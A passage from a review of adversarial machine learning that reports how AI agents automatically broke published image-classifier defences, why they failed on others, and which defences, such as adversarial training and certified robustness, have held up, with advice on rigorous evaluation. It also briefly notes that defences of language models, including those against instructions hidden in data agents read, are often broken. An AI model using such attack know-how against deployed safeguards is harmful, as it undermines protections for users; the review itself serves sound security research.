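The agent failed on more defences at the first stage than at any other. Most often, the defence altered the input in complicated Python code that the agent couldn't convert into the array operations that neural-network software uses. The agent also gave up on some randomised defences after writing a correct version, because the random outputs didn't match exactly. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, largely because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. At the later stages, the usual obstacle was a step with no useful gradient. In one case, the agent invented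 a gradient for a step that had none, using the sum of the input pixels, which gave no useful direction.

The version published at ICML in July 2025 reports better results. The best set of agents together broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the real ones, while Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. These figures are a lower bound on the share of defences that can be broken, since an agent that can't run a program learns nothing about its robustness. They also don't establish how robust each method is, because Carlini and colleagues had to simplify some defences or guess their settings.

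The 37% figure is already out of date as a measure of what agents can do, because the models behind it are from mid-2025 or earlier. In April 2026 Talluri still ranked the gap between simplified and real code second among five open problems in the field, but relied on the preprint's older figures of 75% and 13%. A month earlier, the agents in *Claudini* had designed their record-setting attacks on language models without human intervention. Nobody has reported a comparable run against the image defences.

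Defences for language models are often broken too. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve they attacked, most of them more than 90% of the time. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against instructions hidden in the data that AI agents read, and found that some still gave protection, especially those built into the design of the surrounding system.

### What has survived, and at what cost

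Adversarial training has had the most outside testing, and its accuracy under attack has fallen the least. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for the PGD method in 2018, and its RobustBench entry is now 44.04%, a drop of about three points after several years of better attacks. Other methods on the leaderboard have lost more accuracy. According to Talluri's literature review, AutoAttack's designers re-tested more than 50 defended models in 2020 and got lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points.

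Adversarial training shares some of the problems of other defences. Talluri cites work showing that TRADES, a widely used variant, can mask gradients under some training settings. Adversarially trained models can also be very weak against other kinds of input change. In one benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing. Talluri also tested leading models on several kinds of change and found that their robustness to the worst one was 23.5 points below their average.

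The method lowered clean accuracy in Bunzel's measurements and needs several times as much training computation. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, it also scales poorly to large models.

Certificates have survived because no attack can defeat a correct proof, but the software that checks the proof can fail. Talluri describes SoundnessBench, a test set that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks. Randomised smoothing needs many noisy copies of each image and certifies only a small radius. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that this radius is typically smaller than changes people can't see, and *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security.

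Only two empirical defences survived, both of the same type, so the tally can't fully separate the effect of good testing from that of a good method. It does show that running an adaptive attack is not enough to establish that a defence works. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences tested with one rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, yet they used existing tools to break all thirteen defences they examined. Designers had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, still attribute part of the slow progress on small perturbations to evaluations that lack rigour.

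Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted the claims made for PGD adversarial training, whose designers had already checked for masked gradients. The defence is also easier to test because it has no random step, no optimisation at test time and no part without a gradient. Standard attacks apply to it directly, so a low success rate can't be blamed on the attack's failure to run.

For more complicated defences, Croce and colleagues recommend a sequence of tests that would have caught most of the failures in their table. The designer should first transfer attacks from the undefended network, including perturbations that failed to fool it, and compare the defended and undefended networks under attacks that use only scores or labels. The designer should then run a strong white-box attack on the whole system, with BPDA and EOT where needed. If the tailored attack is weaker than the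 oblivious one, as in Mao and colleagues' and Hwang and colleagues' papers, the designer should suspect a flaw in the attack before concluding that the defence works.

Designers also need to publish code that others can still run years later, or nobody will be able to check their claims.
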